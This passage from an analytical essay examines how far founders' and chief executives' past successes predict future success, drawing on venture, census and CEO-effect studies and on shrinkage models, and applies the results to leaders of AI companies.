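Gompers and colleagues split each repeat founder's first result into two parts. They estimated how likely the founder had been to succeed, based on a few facts about the company and the success rate of other founders in the same industry and year. They call this estimate the market-timing part. They call the difference between the actual result and the estimate managerial skill, which is positive for founders who succeeded and negative for those who failed. That difference also includes the quality of the business idea and any luck specific to that company, so "managerial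 skill" is a somewhat generous label.

Founders' timing and managerial skill both predicted how their next company would do. Founders at the 75th percentile for timing had a 30.5% chance of success, compared with 23.7% for those at the 25th percentile. For managerial skill, the figures were 30.5% and 23.4%.

Gompers and colleagues then tested whether founders who timed one company well also timed the next one well, and found a link that mostly disappears after adjusting for year and industry. If a founder's first company came from an industry and year with a success rate 10 percentage points higher, the next came from an industry and year with a rate about 1.7 points higher. They take this as evidence that timing is a skill, since pure luck would not repeat. But the 1.7 points fall to about 0.4 after adjusting for year, and to about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero, after adjusting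 for both year and industry. About 61% of repeat founders started their second company in the same industry as their first, and the paper notes that the good timing clusters in the internet and biotechnology. A founder who started two biotechnology companies during the same long boom would therefore appear to be skilled at timing, even without that skill.

The managerial result was more robust. In their second companies, founders who had succeeded the first time beat their new peers by about 7 percentage points more than founders who had failed in the same conditions, and this figure changed little whichever adjustments the researchers made. Managerial skill in the first company didn't predict better timing in the next, but good timing did predict beating one's peers later. Gompers and colleagues attribute this mostly to reputation, because engineers and customers prefer a founder who seems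 able to spot what will succeed next.

The paper's summary stresses timing, but the part about managerial skill is more useful for forecasts about AI, because all the competing organisations have picked the same industry and 14 of the 20 start-ups listed above entered it between 2021 and 2023. A talent for spotting booms might explain why Elon Musk is in AI, but it is no reason to expect his company to beat the others that spotted the same boom.

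### Rarer successes and newer data

More recent data point the same way, although companies and venture capital have changed since 2000. Hebert, Tookes and Yimfor (2025), in *Financing The Next VC-Backed Startup*, report that repeat founders, both men and women, succeed more often than others, although women are less likely to found a second venture-backed company. Pang and Levinson (2023), in a university research poster titled *Returns of Firms Founded by Serial Entrepreneurs*, measured investment returns instead of stock-market listings. They found that the second firms of founders who had succeeded once had higher returns than the firms of one-time founders.

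The most detailed recent source is *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), a set of 9,000 anonymous founder profiles built to test how well AI models can pick start-ups. Most of the companies are American and date from 2010 to 2018. Each profile lists the founder's education, jobs and earlier exits (stock-market listings or company sales) as they stood before the company began, so the company's own success can't be counted in its founder's record, as it could have been in the table of AI start-ups.

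VCBench sets a much higher bar for success than a stock-market listing. A company succeeded if it listed or sold at a valuation above $500 million, or if it raised more than $500 million. It failed if it raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and then had no exit and no substantial further funding over eight years. By this definition, 810 of the 9,000 founders (9%) succeeded. Chen and colleagues put the rate among start-ups in general at 1.9%. VCBench contains far more successes than a random sample would, which is sensible for studying something rare, but its success rates don't apply directly to founders outside the sample.

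In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) looked for patterns in 3,600 of the 4,500 public profiles and held back the other 900 to check the results. Among the 3,600, 8.5% of founders with no earlier exit succeeded, compared with 22.8% of those with one exit and 60% of those with two.

The 60% looks like strong support for the slogan about Musk, who has several big companies behind him. But it rests on about five people. Ihlamur reports that 106 founders had at least one exit and that 24.5% of them succeeded, which makes 26. If x of the 106 had two exits, then

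0.228 × (106 − x) + 0.60 × x = 26

and x comes to 4.9. Five founders with three successes gives exactly 60%, and the other 101 founders with 23 successes gives 22.8%, so the figures fit. For three successes in five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to about 95%. If one of those three companies had gone badly, the published figure would have been 40%.

The same arithmetic recovers the whole table behind the percentages:

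| Earlier exits | Succeeded | Failed | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 | 2 | 5 | 60% |
| One | 23 | 78 | 101 | 22.8% |
| None | 298 | 3,196 | 3,494 | 8.5% |
| Total | 324 | 3,276 | 3,600 | 9% |

An earlier exit appears in 26 of the 324 successes (8.0%) and 80 of the 3,276 failures (2.4%), a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. The other 298 successes (92.0%) and 3,196 failures (97.6%) had no earlier exit, so the likelihood ratio for having none is about 0.94.

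With a likelihood ratio of 0.94, the lack of an earlier exit lowers a founder's chance of success only from 9% to 8.5%. The effect is small because nearly all founders lack an exit, whether or not they go on to succeed. Of the 81 successful founders in the profiles that Ihlamur held back, 68 had no earlier exit, and Ihlamur could barely tell these founders from failures by anything else in their careers. If AI start-ups resemble these ones, Dario Amodei's lack of an exit was hardly a reason to lower forecasts for Anthropic.

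Oversampling successes also doesn't distort likelihood ratios, because it doesn't change how common exits are among successes or among failures. Applying the ratio of 3.3 to the 1.9% success rate for ordinary start-ups therefore gives a usable estimate of only about 6%. That is slightly higher than the 5.6% that Chen and colleagues give for companies chosen by top-tier venture capital firms, so knowing only that a founder has had an exit is about as informative as knowing that a leading fund picked the company.

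Only 26 founders with an exit succeeded, so the ratio of 3.3 could easily be anything from about 2 to 5. For the 900 held-back profiles, Ihlamur's published score for the rule "predict success if the founder has had an exit" implies that 36 founders had had an exit and 13 of them succeeded, which gives a ratio of 5.7. The ratio for all 4,500 profiles together is about 3.8.

Ihlamur also tested whether other parts of a founder's career help predict success, using 28 measures built from job histories, degrees and exits. On the held-back profiles, the best model using all 28 scored 0.303 on the benchmark's scale, while the exit rule alone scored 0.289. A degree from a famous university did not help, and the founders the model wrongly picked as winners had, on average, more prestigious degrees than those it picked correctly. Among founders without an exit, the most useful single measure was whether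 their earlier career matched the new company's industry, but it separated successes from failures only weakly.

### Why the newer ratio is larger

A likelihood ratio of 3.3 is about twice the 1.6 from the older venture data. In the AI table, 15% of start-ups led at some time. With that as the base rate, a ratio of 1.6 would raise the forecast to 22% and a ratio of 3.3 would raise it to 37%, before any allowance for luck or for moving into a new industry.

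The ratio is probably larger when the bar for success is higher. If able founders do slightly better across the board, their relative advantage is greatest at the extreme, just as a slightly taller population has many more people above two metres. Leading the frontier is an extreme outcome, which is a reason to use the newer figure.

Other reasons for the gap have less to do with ability. Gompers and colleagues adjusted for industry, year, location and investors, whereas the 3.3 figure is a raw comparison. VCBench also leaves out companies with middling outcomes, such as a $50 million sale, which it counts as neither successes nor failures. If founders with an earlier exit often end up with such companies, the omission makes those founders look rarer among companies that fell short of success than they are.

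VCBench's rule that raising $500 million counts as success is the biggest problem for anyone forecasting AI. Investors give money more readily to people with a record, so a founder's reputation can produce the "success" that the record is supposed to predict. Inflection would count as a success because it raised $1.3 billion in 2023, though it gave up on frontier models less than a year later. So would Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of their 810 successes qualified by raising money alone, so we can't subtract this effect, but it must push the ratio upwards.

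Another choice may have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues removed founders whom AI models had identified at least twice from anonymous profiles, so that the models couldn't rely on recognising people. This is right for a test of AI models, but recognisable founders tend to be famous, so the dataset probably contains few people like Musk. We can't tell whether including them would have raised the ratio.

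Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) assumed a smaller effect in *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*. They simulated the results of investment funds, giving repeat founders an average 2.6% chance of building a giant company, against 1.8% for first-time founders, an odds ratio of about 1.5. They chose these figures as inputs rather than measuring them, and the figures apply to all repeat founders, whether or not their earlier company did well. The ratio therefore gives some idea of what people who work on venture capital consider plausible, but it is not evidence that the other ratios are too high.

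### Whether founders are born better or learn

Data on venture capital leave out nearly every business in the world and make it hard to separate people who were always good at founding companies from people who became good at it. Several economists have studied this question using official records of entire populations of firms, most of which are small. Shaw and Sørensen (2017) begin their study of Denmark by asking whether Musk and Steve Jobs are "just a few visible outliers", but the median firm in their data had only one worker, the owner.

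Lafontaine and Shaw (2014), in *Serial Entrepreneurship*, used tax records of almost 2.3 million small retail businesses that opened in Texas between 1990 and 2011. A quarter of these businesses had owners who had started at least one before. Lafontaine and Shaw measured success by how long a business stayed open, and found that experienced owners' businesses lasted longer. This held when they compared each owner's later businesses with the same owner's earlier ones, which controls for any talent that stays constant through life. They conclude that running a business teaches general skills, some of which carry over even between different kinds of shop.

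The effect in Texas is small. A founder's second business lasted about 7% longer than a newcomer's, according to Shaw and Sørensen's summary of the research. The median Texas shop stayed open for 24 months (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2014), so 7% would be less than two extra months.

Comparing an owner's first firm with their second also has a weakness. Many people start a second firm because the first one closed early. Some early closures are bad luck, so the second firm would tend to last longer even if the owner had learned nothing. In the Danish records used in Shaw and Sørensen's working paper, the first firms of repeat founders were 17% more likely to close in a given month than the firms of people who only ever started one, and their second firms were 23% less likely to close. Learning would produce this pattern, but so would bad luck with the first firm and ordinary luck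 with the second.

*The Productivity Advantage of Serial Entrepreneurs* (Shaw and Sørensen, 2019), the published version of the Danish study, reports that repeat founders' firms had 98% higher sales than those of one-time founders, and were 49% more productive after allowing for the extra money and staff they started with. The working paper put these advantages at 67% and 39%, so their size depends a good deal on how the researchers handled the data, although their direction didn't change. Repeat founders' firms were ahead from the day they opened, and their productivity didn't grow faster afterwards. Differences in education didn't explain the lead. Shaw and Sørensen leave open whether these founders were born with more talent, learned from parents or employers, or learned by running firms.

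Shaw and Sørensen came closer to an answer in a later study. *Coming of Age* (2022) followed Danes who opened a first firm before age 35 and found that sales nearly doubled between the first firm and the second. They credit learning and investment in the business. Young founders who kept the first firm going while starting another did best, which could also mean that a healthy first firm helped pay for the second.

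De Vera, Félix and colleagues (2025), in *Serial Entrepreneurs and the Macroeconomy*, find signs that serial entrepreneurs both learn from experience and differ from other owners to begin with. They used a Portuguese census of every private firm with an employee from 1986 to 2017, and defined a serial entrepreneur as someone who owns at least two firms at once, which 3.5% of owners did. These owners' first firms had 9.3 workers on average and their later firms had 11.9, compared with 5.4 for other people's firms. After adjusting for age, industry and year, the later firms were about a quarter larger than the first ones, which De Vera and colleagues take as a sign of learning. The first firms had already outperformed other people's firms, which they take as a sign that serial owners were different from the start.

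The success of serial owners' first firms is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. An owner whose first firm prospers has the money and confidence to open another, so the first firms of serial owners will include many lucky ones. De Vera and colleagues have better evidence from before these people owned a firm. Serial owners had about 1.4 more years of schooling than other owners and earned about 25% more per hour in their last job before starting out. Luck in business can't have caused either difference. Owners' characteristics, mainly education and earlier wages, account for 18% to 43% of the serial owners' advantage, depending on whether it is measured by size, survival, growth or productivity. More than half of the advantage isn't explained by anything the researchers could observe about the owners.

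None of these population studies directly measures whether past success predicts later success, because "serial" only means having owned more than one firm, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The closest evidence is the comparison between people who owned firms at the same time, and so had kept the first one alive, and people who closed one before opening the next. In the Danish working paper, owners of overlapping firms were 46% more productive than one-time founders, and owners who went from one firm to the next were 22% more productive. In Portugal, owners who had run firms one after another performed much like people who had only ever owned one. This fits Gompers and colleagues' finding that starting a company again helps much less than having succeeded with one, though a closed firm did not necessarily fail, since its owner may have retired or sold it.

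The choice of dataset changes how much an AI leader's record should count. Sam Altman's sale of Loopt would probably count as an earlier exit in VCBench, where exits have a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. In the older venture data it is a failure, since Loopt never filed for a listing and its $43.4 million price was below even the looser $50 million threshold. His odds there would be only about 5% better than a first-time founder's. Demis Hassabis's games studio closed after seven years. If Lafontaine and Shaw are right that founders learn, that experience helped DeepMind. In the venture data, though, founders who failed once have almost the same odds of success as first-time founders.

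## How much of a record is skill

Gompers and colleagues estimate that one earlier success raises a founder's chance of succeeding from about 21% to 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. Each further success should raise the odds by less, because the first already suggests that the founder is good. Multiplying the odds by 1.6 for each of four successes would give about 64%, which is too high.

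### Moving a record towards the average

Any result a leader achieves can be split into three parts:

observed result = group mean + skill + luck

Skill is how far above or below the average this person would perform over many attempts, and luck is whatever would not repeat. We see only the total. But if we know how much people in the group differ in skill, and how much luck moves their results, we can work out how much of an unusual result to expect again. Statisticians measure both with the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The share of the variance that comes from skill is called the reliability:

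reliability = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck)

best estimate = group mean + reliability × (observed − group mean)

Moving the estimate towards the group mean in this way is called shrinkage. Suppose companies in some industry grow by 10% a year on average, and one leader's company grew by 50%. With a reliability of 0.25, the best estimate of that leader's usual growth is 10 + 0.25 × 40, or 20%. Among all the leaders who finished 40 points above average, skill accounts for about 10 points on average and luck for the other 30, and there is no reason to expect the luck again. (This is exact if skill and luck both follow bell curves. Otherwise it is the best straight-line guess.)

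Longer records need less shrinkage because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel. Averaging n results divides the variance of luck by n and leaves the variance of skill unchanged. The reliability of the average is therefore n / (n + k), where k is the variance of luck in a single result divided by the variance of skill. In the example k is 3, so reliability reaches one half after three results and three quarters after nine. Founders' records are short compared with those of basketball players, who take thousands of shots in a career, because very few people found more than four companies.

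### The version for counting successes

Founders' records usually come as counts, such as two successes in three companies. The usual tool for this is the Beta distribution, a curve that describes how the chance of success varies from one founder to another. It has two settings, a and b, which behave like successes and failures that everybody is credited with before starting. A founder with s successes in n ventures then has an estimated chance of

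(a + s) / (a + b + n)

Setting the chance of success at 21% for a founder with no earlier ventures (s = 0, n = 0) and at 30% after one success in one venture gives a = 1.6 and b = 6.1. The formula is shrinkage again, with k equal to a + b, or 7.8 using the unrounded values. One venture therefore has a reliability of only 11%, and a founder would need about eight ventures before their own record counted for as much as the group average.

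| Earlier ventures, all successful | Chance that the next succeeds | Odds compared with a first-time founder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1 |
| One | 30% | 1.6 times |
| Two | 37% | 2.2 times |
| Three | 43% | 2.8 times |
| Four | 48% | 3.4 times |

Only the first two rows come from Gompers and colleagues. The other three are calculated from the formula, without any data on founders who had succeeded two, three or four times. Failures, which are harder to find than successes, lower the estimates. For example, the formula gives 41% for four successes in six ventures.

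The fitted curve also implies that founders' chances of success vary widely. About two-thirds of founders have a chance between 7% and 35%, and even those near the top of that range are more likely to fail than succeed.

We can check the curve at one point, the chance that founders who failed once succeed the next time. The curve gives 19%, while Gompers and colleagues estimated 21.8%. Learning, or investors' choice of which failed founders to back again, could account for the difference. In this model, the gap in success rates between founders who succeeded once and founders who failed once is 1 / (a + b + 1). Fitting the curve to the measured gap of 8.4 percentage points instead gives 42% after four successes. The ends of the gap's confidence interval, about 3 and 14 points, give 30% and 52%, so 48% is towards the optimistic end of the range.

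The calculation also assumes that every venture is equally hard and counts the same. Under the venture study's rule, SpaceX did not count as a success when Musk started xAI in 2023, because it had not yet listed its shares. The calculation assumes too that every venture starts with the same resources, but a founder who has just sold a company can hire better people and raise more money. If some of the jump from 21% to 30% comes from these advantages, founders differ less in skill than the curve implies.

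*Underdogs and one-hit wonders* formally models this last problem and finds effects that fit the model in data on Canadian ice hockey players. When an early success raises everyone's later chances to a high level, succeeding after an initial failure can be a better sign of quality than succeeding twice. Suppose a first success brings in so much money that able founders then succeed 60% of the time and ordinary ones 55%. The second success is only 1.1 times as common among the able, so it is almost no evidence of ability. Demis Hassabis, whose games studio closed before he co-founded DeepMind, may deserve more credit than a simple count of his successes would give him.

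### How much of a company's results to credit to its chief executive

Researchers can also measure skill at large listed companies, which publish accounts every year and change their chief executives fairly often. They usually look at return on assets, a year's profit as a percentage of what the company owns. Across thousands of yearly results, they calculate how much of the variation the year, industry and firm account for, then how much more the chief executive accounts for. That extra share is the CEO effect, and most estimates put it near 15%.

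In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza argued that most of the measured effect of CEOs on company results was chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017) describe his method in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*. He first measured a CEO effect of 17.7% in the usual way, then replaced every company's results with random numbers and repeated the analysis. Although no CEO could have influenced these numbers, the analysis still attributed 13.3% of the variation to CEOs. Fitza subtracted the top of the range he got from 100 such trials, 13.8%, from his original estimate and concluded that only about 4% to 5% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

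The random data produce an effect because most chief executives serve for only a few years. The average of three random numbers is almost never exactly zero, and the method attributes the difference to whoever was in charge for those three years. The size of this error is predictable because, in random data, each label added to the analysis accounts for, on average, one observation's worth of variation. Quigley and Graffin's sample had 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 firms with 3,627 chief executives. Once every firm has its own label, it takes 2,228 more to tell the chief executives apart, and 2,228 divided by 20,348 is about 11%. When Quigley and Graffin repeated Fitza's experiment on this sample, they got 11.0%.

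Quigley and Graffin objected to subtracting the full 11 points that chance produced in random data. Random data contain only luck, so the chief executives' names can pick up more of it there than in real data, where the year, industry, firm and chief executive together account for more than half of the variation. The unexplained part is 44% in the real data and 82% in the random data. Scaling the 11 points down in proportion gives about 6, so chance would explain roughly 6 of the 18 points that Quigley and Graffin measured in their real data. They made the correction with adjusted R-squared, a standard statistic that lowers the explained share to account for the number of labels used. The corrected CEO effect was 13.0% in the real data and 0.0% in the random data.

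Quigley and Graffin also tried a multilevel model. It estimates how widely chief executives differ as a group instead of crediting each with their own average, and in that sense it has shrinkage built in. It put the CEO effect at 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data, so they were right on the narrow point that the method doesn't create the whole effect.

In *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) replied that luck, unlike the random numbers in his first experiment, is not independent from one year to the next. He found that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from chance whichever method is used. A new chief executive may, for example, inherit a product that sells well for a decade, and no statistical model can separate such lasting luck from good management.

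Quigley and Graffin conceded that they could not rule out lasting luck as part of the CEO effect. Their example is Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. They suggested that such events would cancel out over many chief executives, since luck can make a talented one look ordinary as easily as the reverse. Lasting luck would cancel out of an average, but the CEO effect measures how widely results differ, and luck unrelated to skill adds to that variation.

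Later work has tended to find larger effects without settling how much of them is skill. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) replaced the simple labels for firm and industry with closer descriptions of the conditions each chief executive faced, which gave a much higher estimate. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The "CEO in context" technique revisited*, repeated the analysis on 33,996 yearly results, compared with 4,866 in the original. After adjusting for the number of variables, they credited chief executives with about a third of the variation. The share was smaller in larger firms and for chief executives who had served longer. We would expect a smaller share over long tenures if the measure still contains luck, because good and bad years have more time to even out.

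A leader's record can also reflect other people's skill. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other top managers and found that the other managers matter too, though less than the chief executives. By that finding, some of what people credit to Musk at SpaceX would belong to Gwynne Shotwell.

### What 5%, 15% or 30% would mean for a forecast

Estimates from about 5% to about a third sound far apart. To see how much the disagreement matters, suppose that leadership and everything else both follow bell curves, and take two firms at random. The chance that the one with the better leader does better is

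1/2 + arcsin(√share) / π

where the share is the fraction of the differences between firms that leaders explain. A harder test, closer to the AI race, has ten firms competing for first place. One has a leader two standard deviations above average, which means in the top 2% or so, and the other nine have leaders picked at random.

| Share explained by leaders | Better-led of two firms does better | Firm with the outstanding leader finishes first of ten |
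|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 57% | 18% |
| 15% | 63% | 26% |
| 30% | 68% | 36% |

In a contest between two firms, the chance that the firm with the outstanding leader wins differs by 11 percentage points between the lowest and highest academic estimates of how much leaders matter. Among ten firms, an outstanding leader roughly doubles the odds of coming first if Fitza is right and multiplies them by five on the highest estimates, but the leader's firm is still more likely to lose than to win. The last column also overstates the advantage a forecaster should assume, because it is calculated as if we knew the leader was in the top 2%, and a forecaster has only a short and noisy record to go on.

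These shares come from ordinary listed companies, and the method leaves out some of the cases forecasters care about most. Fitza and his critics both dropped firms that had one chief executive throughout the period, because the executive's effect can't be separated from the firm's. Meta would be excluded, since only Mark Zuckerberg has ever run it.

### When the chief executive falls ill or dies

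Boards don't choose when a chief executive falls ill or dies, so these events come close to a natural experiment on what leaders contribute.

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used a sample of almost 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 to study how companies performed while their chief executives were in hospital. According to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen worked, stays of five to seven days cut profitability by 7% that year, and stays of ten days or more cut the operating return on assets by one percentage point. Hospital stays by other senior managers had less than half the effect. The damage was greater when the chief executive was young, and in growing industries that depend on skilled staff, as AI laboratories do. Because the study compares a chief executive at work with the same one in hospital, it shows that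 a firm needs someone running it, but not whether a different person would have run it as well.

Leaders' deaths come closer to showing how much of a record is skill, because a successor takes over. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs and found that sales at the larger start-ups fell by about 60% on average, while small ones often closed. They attribute the damage more to the loss of what was special about the founder than to the disruption of changing leaders.

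At large public companies, the sudden death of a chief executive has an average effect on the share price close to zero, but individual cases vary widely. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) covers 449 American chief executives who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. In the four days around the news of a sudden death, the company's shares fell by an average of 1.0% relative to the market, which is too little to tell from chance. But in a tenth of cases they fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. The gap between younger and older chief executives was widest among founders. Shares fell by 5.9% on average after the death of a founder younger than 59, and rose by 7.0% after the death of one older than 65. Newly listed companies also lost more than established ones.

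Investors' reactions seem to have been well informed. Over the next three years, the third of companies whose shares had reacted worst failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Age, tenure, founder status, company size and the other facts Jenter and colleagues recorded explained only a small part of the reactions, so most of what investors knew about these leaders was not in a short biography.

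*Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (Quigley, Crossland and Campbell, 2017) examined 240 sudden deaths of chief executives from 1950 to 2009. The share price rose after 42% of them. The average movement, up or down, grew from 3.0% in the first twenty years to 7.9% in the last twenty, so investors came to believe that chief executives matter more, whether they help or harm the company.

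The share price reaction to losing a leader measures how much more investors expected that leader to add from then on than a successor would. It excludes what the leader had already built, which stays with the company. This is the right quantity for a forecast, and it is smaller than leaders' reputations suggest. Even for young founders, investors put the average loss at around 6% of the company's value.

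Replacing a living founder can have the opposite effect from losing one. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found that start-ups backed by venture capital did worse after replacing a founder, but suspected that this was because struggling companies were the most likely to replace one. To isolate the effect of replacement, they used changes in fourteen American states' laws on whether employees may join a competitor, which made outside executives easier or harder to hire for reasons unrelated to any one start-up. They found that replacing founders appears to improve performance. Investors presumably replace the founders they think are holding the company back. Founders as a group therefore have a large effect on performance, and for a good number of them that effect is negative.

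### Chief executives on their second job

The most direct test is whether successful chief executives succeed again at another company. *Predicting CEO Success*, by the recruiting firm Spencer Stuart, covers 855 people who had run large American companies in the S&P 500. Of those who had led an S&P 500 company more than once, 97% beat the stock market in their first post and only 38% did so in later ones. Seven in ten did better the first time, and the median gap between the two jobs was 7 percentage points a year.

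The 97% is mostly a result of how boards hire. They rarely give a second large company to somebody who did badly with the first, so nearly everyone in the comparison had a good first run, partly through luck. Regression to the mean would bring the second result back towards the ordinary rate, which was about 55% for first-time chief executives, but the actual 38% is well below that. Putting these numbers into the shrinkage formula gives a reliability of about −0.4, which is impossible if only skill and luck are at work, so something else must have pulled the second results down.

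Spencer Stuart suggests that boards may bring in experienced people for the hardest jobs, and that what worked at one company may not suit another. The measure could also be part of the reason, because beating the market means doing better than investors expected. Investors expect more from a star, so the share price may already be high when the star begins work. The sample is also small, since only 106 of the 855 had run a public company before.

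The result is similar for return on assets, which doesn't depend on investors' expectations. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The CEO Experience Trap*, Hamori and Koyuncu describe the 501 people who were running S&P 500 companies in 2005. About a fifth had been a chief executive before, and in the three years after they took over, their companies had lower returns on assets than those led by first-time chief executives. Hamori and Koyuncu mention that experienced chief executives may inherit companies in worse financial trouble.

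Korn Ferry, another recruiting firm, got the opposite result in *The Hidden Cost of First-Time CEOs*. Companies that hired an experienced chief executive had an average one-year share return of 36.3%, compared with 16.3% for those that hired a first-timer. Companies that kept their existing chief executive did better than both, at 42.6%. One year is very short, and Korn Ferry describes the findings as "directional rather than predictive". The two firms' results may conflict less than they seem to, because Spencer Stuart also found that experienced chief executives start faster, mainly by cutting costs, and fade after about the fourth year.

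Both firms sell advice on choosing chief executives, so they have a stake in the findings, and none of these studies adjusts fully for the state of the company that the newcomer took over. The studies also concern people whom a board hired to run an existing company, whereas Musk and Altman started or co-founded theirs. The drop in performance still carries over to founders. A group picked because nearly all of them had beaten the market did so less than half the time when they tried again.

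### Whether an exceptional record deserves extra weight

Musk's admirers could accept all of this but say that it applies only to ordinary successful people. He has built several of the most valuable companies in the world, and perhaps his record should count for more than a formula fitted to typical founders allows.

There is a serious version of this argument. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, point out that the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the total value. If ability were as unequal as that, a few founders would be far better than everyone else, and a run of successes would be the way to spot them. The figures of 21% and 30% can't exclude this. They fit the Beta curve, but they fit equally well a population in which 21 founders out of 22 have an 18% chance of success and the remaining one has an 84%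 chance. The two descriptions agree about founders with no successes or one, and after that they separate quickly:

| Earlier successes | Beta curve | One superstar in 22 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 37% | 52% |
| Three | 43% | 73% |
| Four | 48% | 81% |

So the dispute about exceptional records is about whether such superstars exist. Ihlamur's dataset is only weak evidence that they do. Three of its five founders with two earlier exits succeeded, but a Beta curve fitted to the other founders gives a 33% success rate after two exits, and at that rate three or more out of five would succeed about one time in five.

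The inequality in company values is also weak evidence of skill, since markets where one company wins most of the customers can turn small differences in ability, or a lucky start, into huge differences in value. In 2012, the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that the most extreme performers may be *less* able, on average, than people who did merely very well. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains their two models. In the first, success makes further success more likely, as when a product becomes more popular because people have heard of it. This helps extremely able people little, because they are rare and would have done well anyway. Moderately able people are common, and the ones who get an early lucky break can overtake the most able and crowd the very top. In the second, results contain much random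 noise, and the luckiest of the many moderately able people again fill the highest places.

Risk-taking can produce the same pattern. In an invented example, half of all founders are steady and half are gamblers, and the two groups have the same average skill. Luck varies as much as skill among the steady founders and three times as much among the gamblers. The table's unit is the standard deviation of skill.

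| Result, compared with the average | Chance that the founder is a gambler | Best estimate of skill |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 35% | 0.36 |
| +2 | 50% | 0.60 |
| +3 | 73% | 0.62 |
| +4 | 92% | 0.53 |
| +5 | 99% | 0.53 |

In the example, a founder with a result of +5 is probably less skilled than one with +3, because steady founders almost never reach +5. Beyond about +6, the skill estimate rises above its earlier peak, because nearly all the founders left are gamblers and the more skilled gamblers go further. Ordinary shrinkage misses this pattern because it treats every founder's results as equally reliable evidence of skill. Musk put most of his PayPal money into SpaceX and Tesla, and both nearly went bankrupt in 2008, so he looks more like the gamblers in the example than the steady founders.

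Evidence that the pattern exists outside models is mixed. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the intelligence scores of 59,000 Swedish men, tested as military conscripts, with their pay in later life. Scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) repeated the comparison with similar Finnish data and found that scores climbed faster near the top. Terviö's draft is preliminary and doesn't explain the difference. Neither study measures the skill of running a company, so they can show at most that Denrell and Liu's result doesn't hold everywhere.

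The models give more reason to discount the size of a success than the number of successes. Tesla's stock market value is one very large result, and a forecaster who counts it as twenty ordinary successes is making the mistake shown in the table above. Repeated successes are better evidence of skill, because a gambler's later bets should often fail, but only if the successes are independent. SpaceX and Tesla are not fully independent, because they drew on the same fortune and reputation in the same years.

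A sample of about a hundred founders with two earlier successes would probably be enough to tell a 37% success rate from a 52% one, which would show whether superstars are common enough to matter. Without such a sample, the Beta column is the safer choice for forecasting. There is no sign, at least among hired chief executives, of a group that keeps winning 84% of the time.

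## How selection distorts the records we see

Forecasters usually hear about a founder because something went well. Before treating a strong record as a sign of skill, a forecaster needs to know how many equally strong records would exist if skill played no part.

Suppose 1,000 founders each start four ventures, and every venture has a 20% chance of success whoever runs it. The chance of exactly three successes is 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8, or 2.56%, and the chance of four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. About 27 of the founders will therefore have three or more successes by luck alone.

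Only the excess over 27 is evidence of skill. If founders' abilities varied as much as on the Beta curve in the last section, with the same 20% average, about 58 would have three or more successes. About 40% of their next ventures would succeed, twice the average rate but still less than half.

The number of founders expected to have strong records by luck alone also depends heavily on the base rate. It is 12 if each venture has a 15% chance of success and 51 if the chance is 25%. Someone who saw 58 strong records and believed the base rate was 20% would find plenty of evidence of skill, but if the true rate were 25%, almost none of that evidence would remain.

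### When picking a winner does no harm

If we have the right distribution of ability for all founders and a person's record is complete, we should shrink our estimate of their ability towards the average as usual, but not mark them down further because we noticed them for their success.

In the example with varying abilities, about 49 founders have exactly three successes in four ventures, and their average chance of succeeding next time is 39%. That is our estimate for a founder with three successes whether we picked the name at random or found it by searching the whole list for impressive records, because either way the founder is one of those 49.

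Classical statistics requires a correction when people look at the data before deciding which result to study, but Bayesian statistics, which starts from a distribution of plausible values and updates it, doesn't. The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this in 1994, and others call it his selection paradox. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated it with simulated drugs in groups of ten. Luck contributed four times as much variance to the measurements as real differences between the drugs did. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 groups and the drug with the highest measurement in another 500. In both cases, a drug's true strength was on average about a fifth of its measured strength (0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners). The winners' raw measurements were far too high, but ordinary shrinkage, which pulls every measurement toward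 the average, already corrected for that.

Senn explains that a starting distribution is equivalent to having already seen an enormous number of drugs, so the nine losers in a group add almost no information. This argument is weakest in practice here, because forecasters haven't seen an enormous number of founders with long records. In a comment below Senn (2013), *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Dawid warned that choosing what to study after seeing the data can make the answer far more sensitive to the starting distribution. For example, the founders we hear about are those with four successes, and the Beta curve and the superstar model from the last section disagree widely about them.

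### Missing failures, wrong peers and repeated credit

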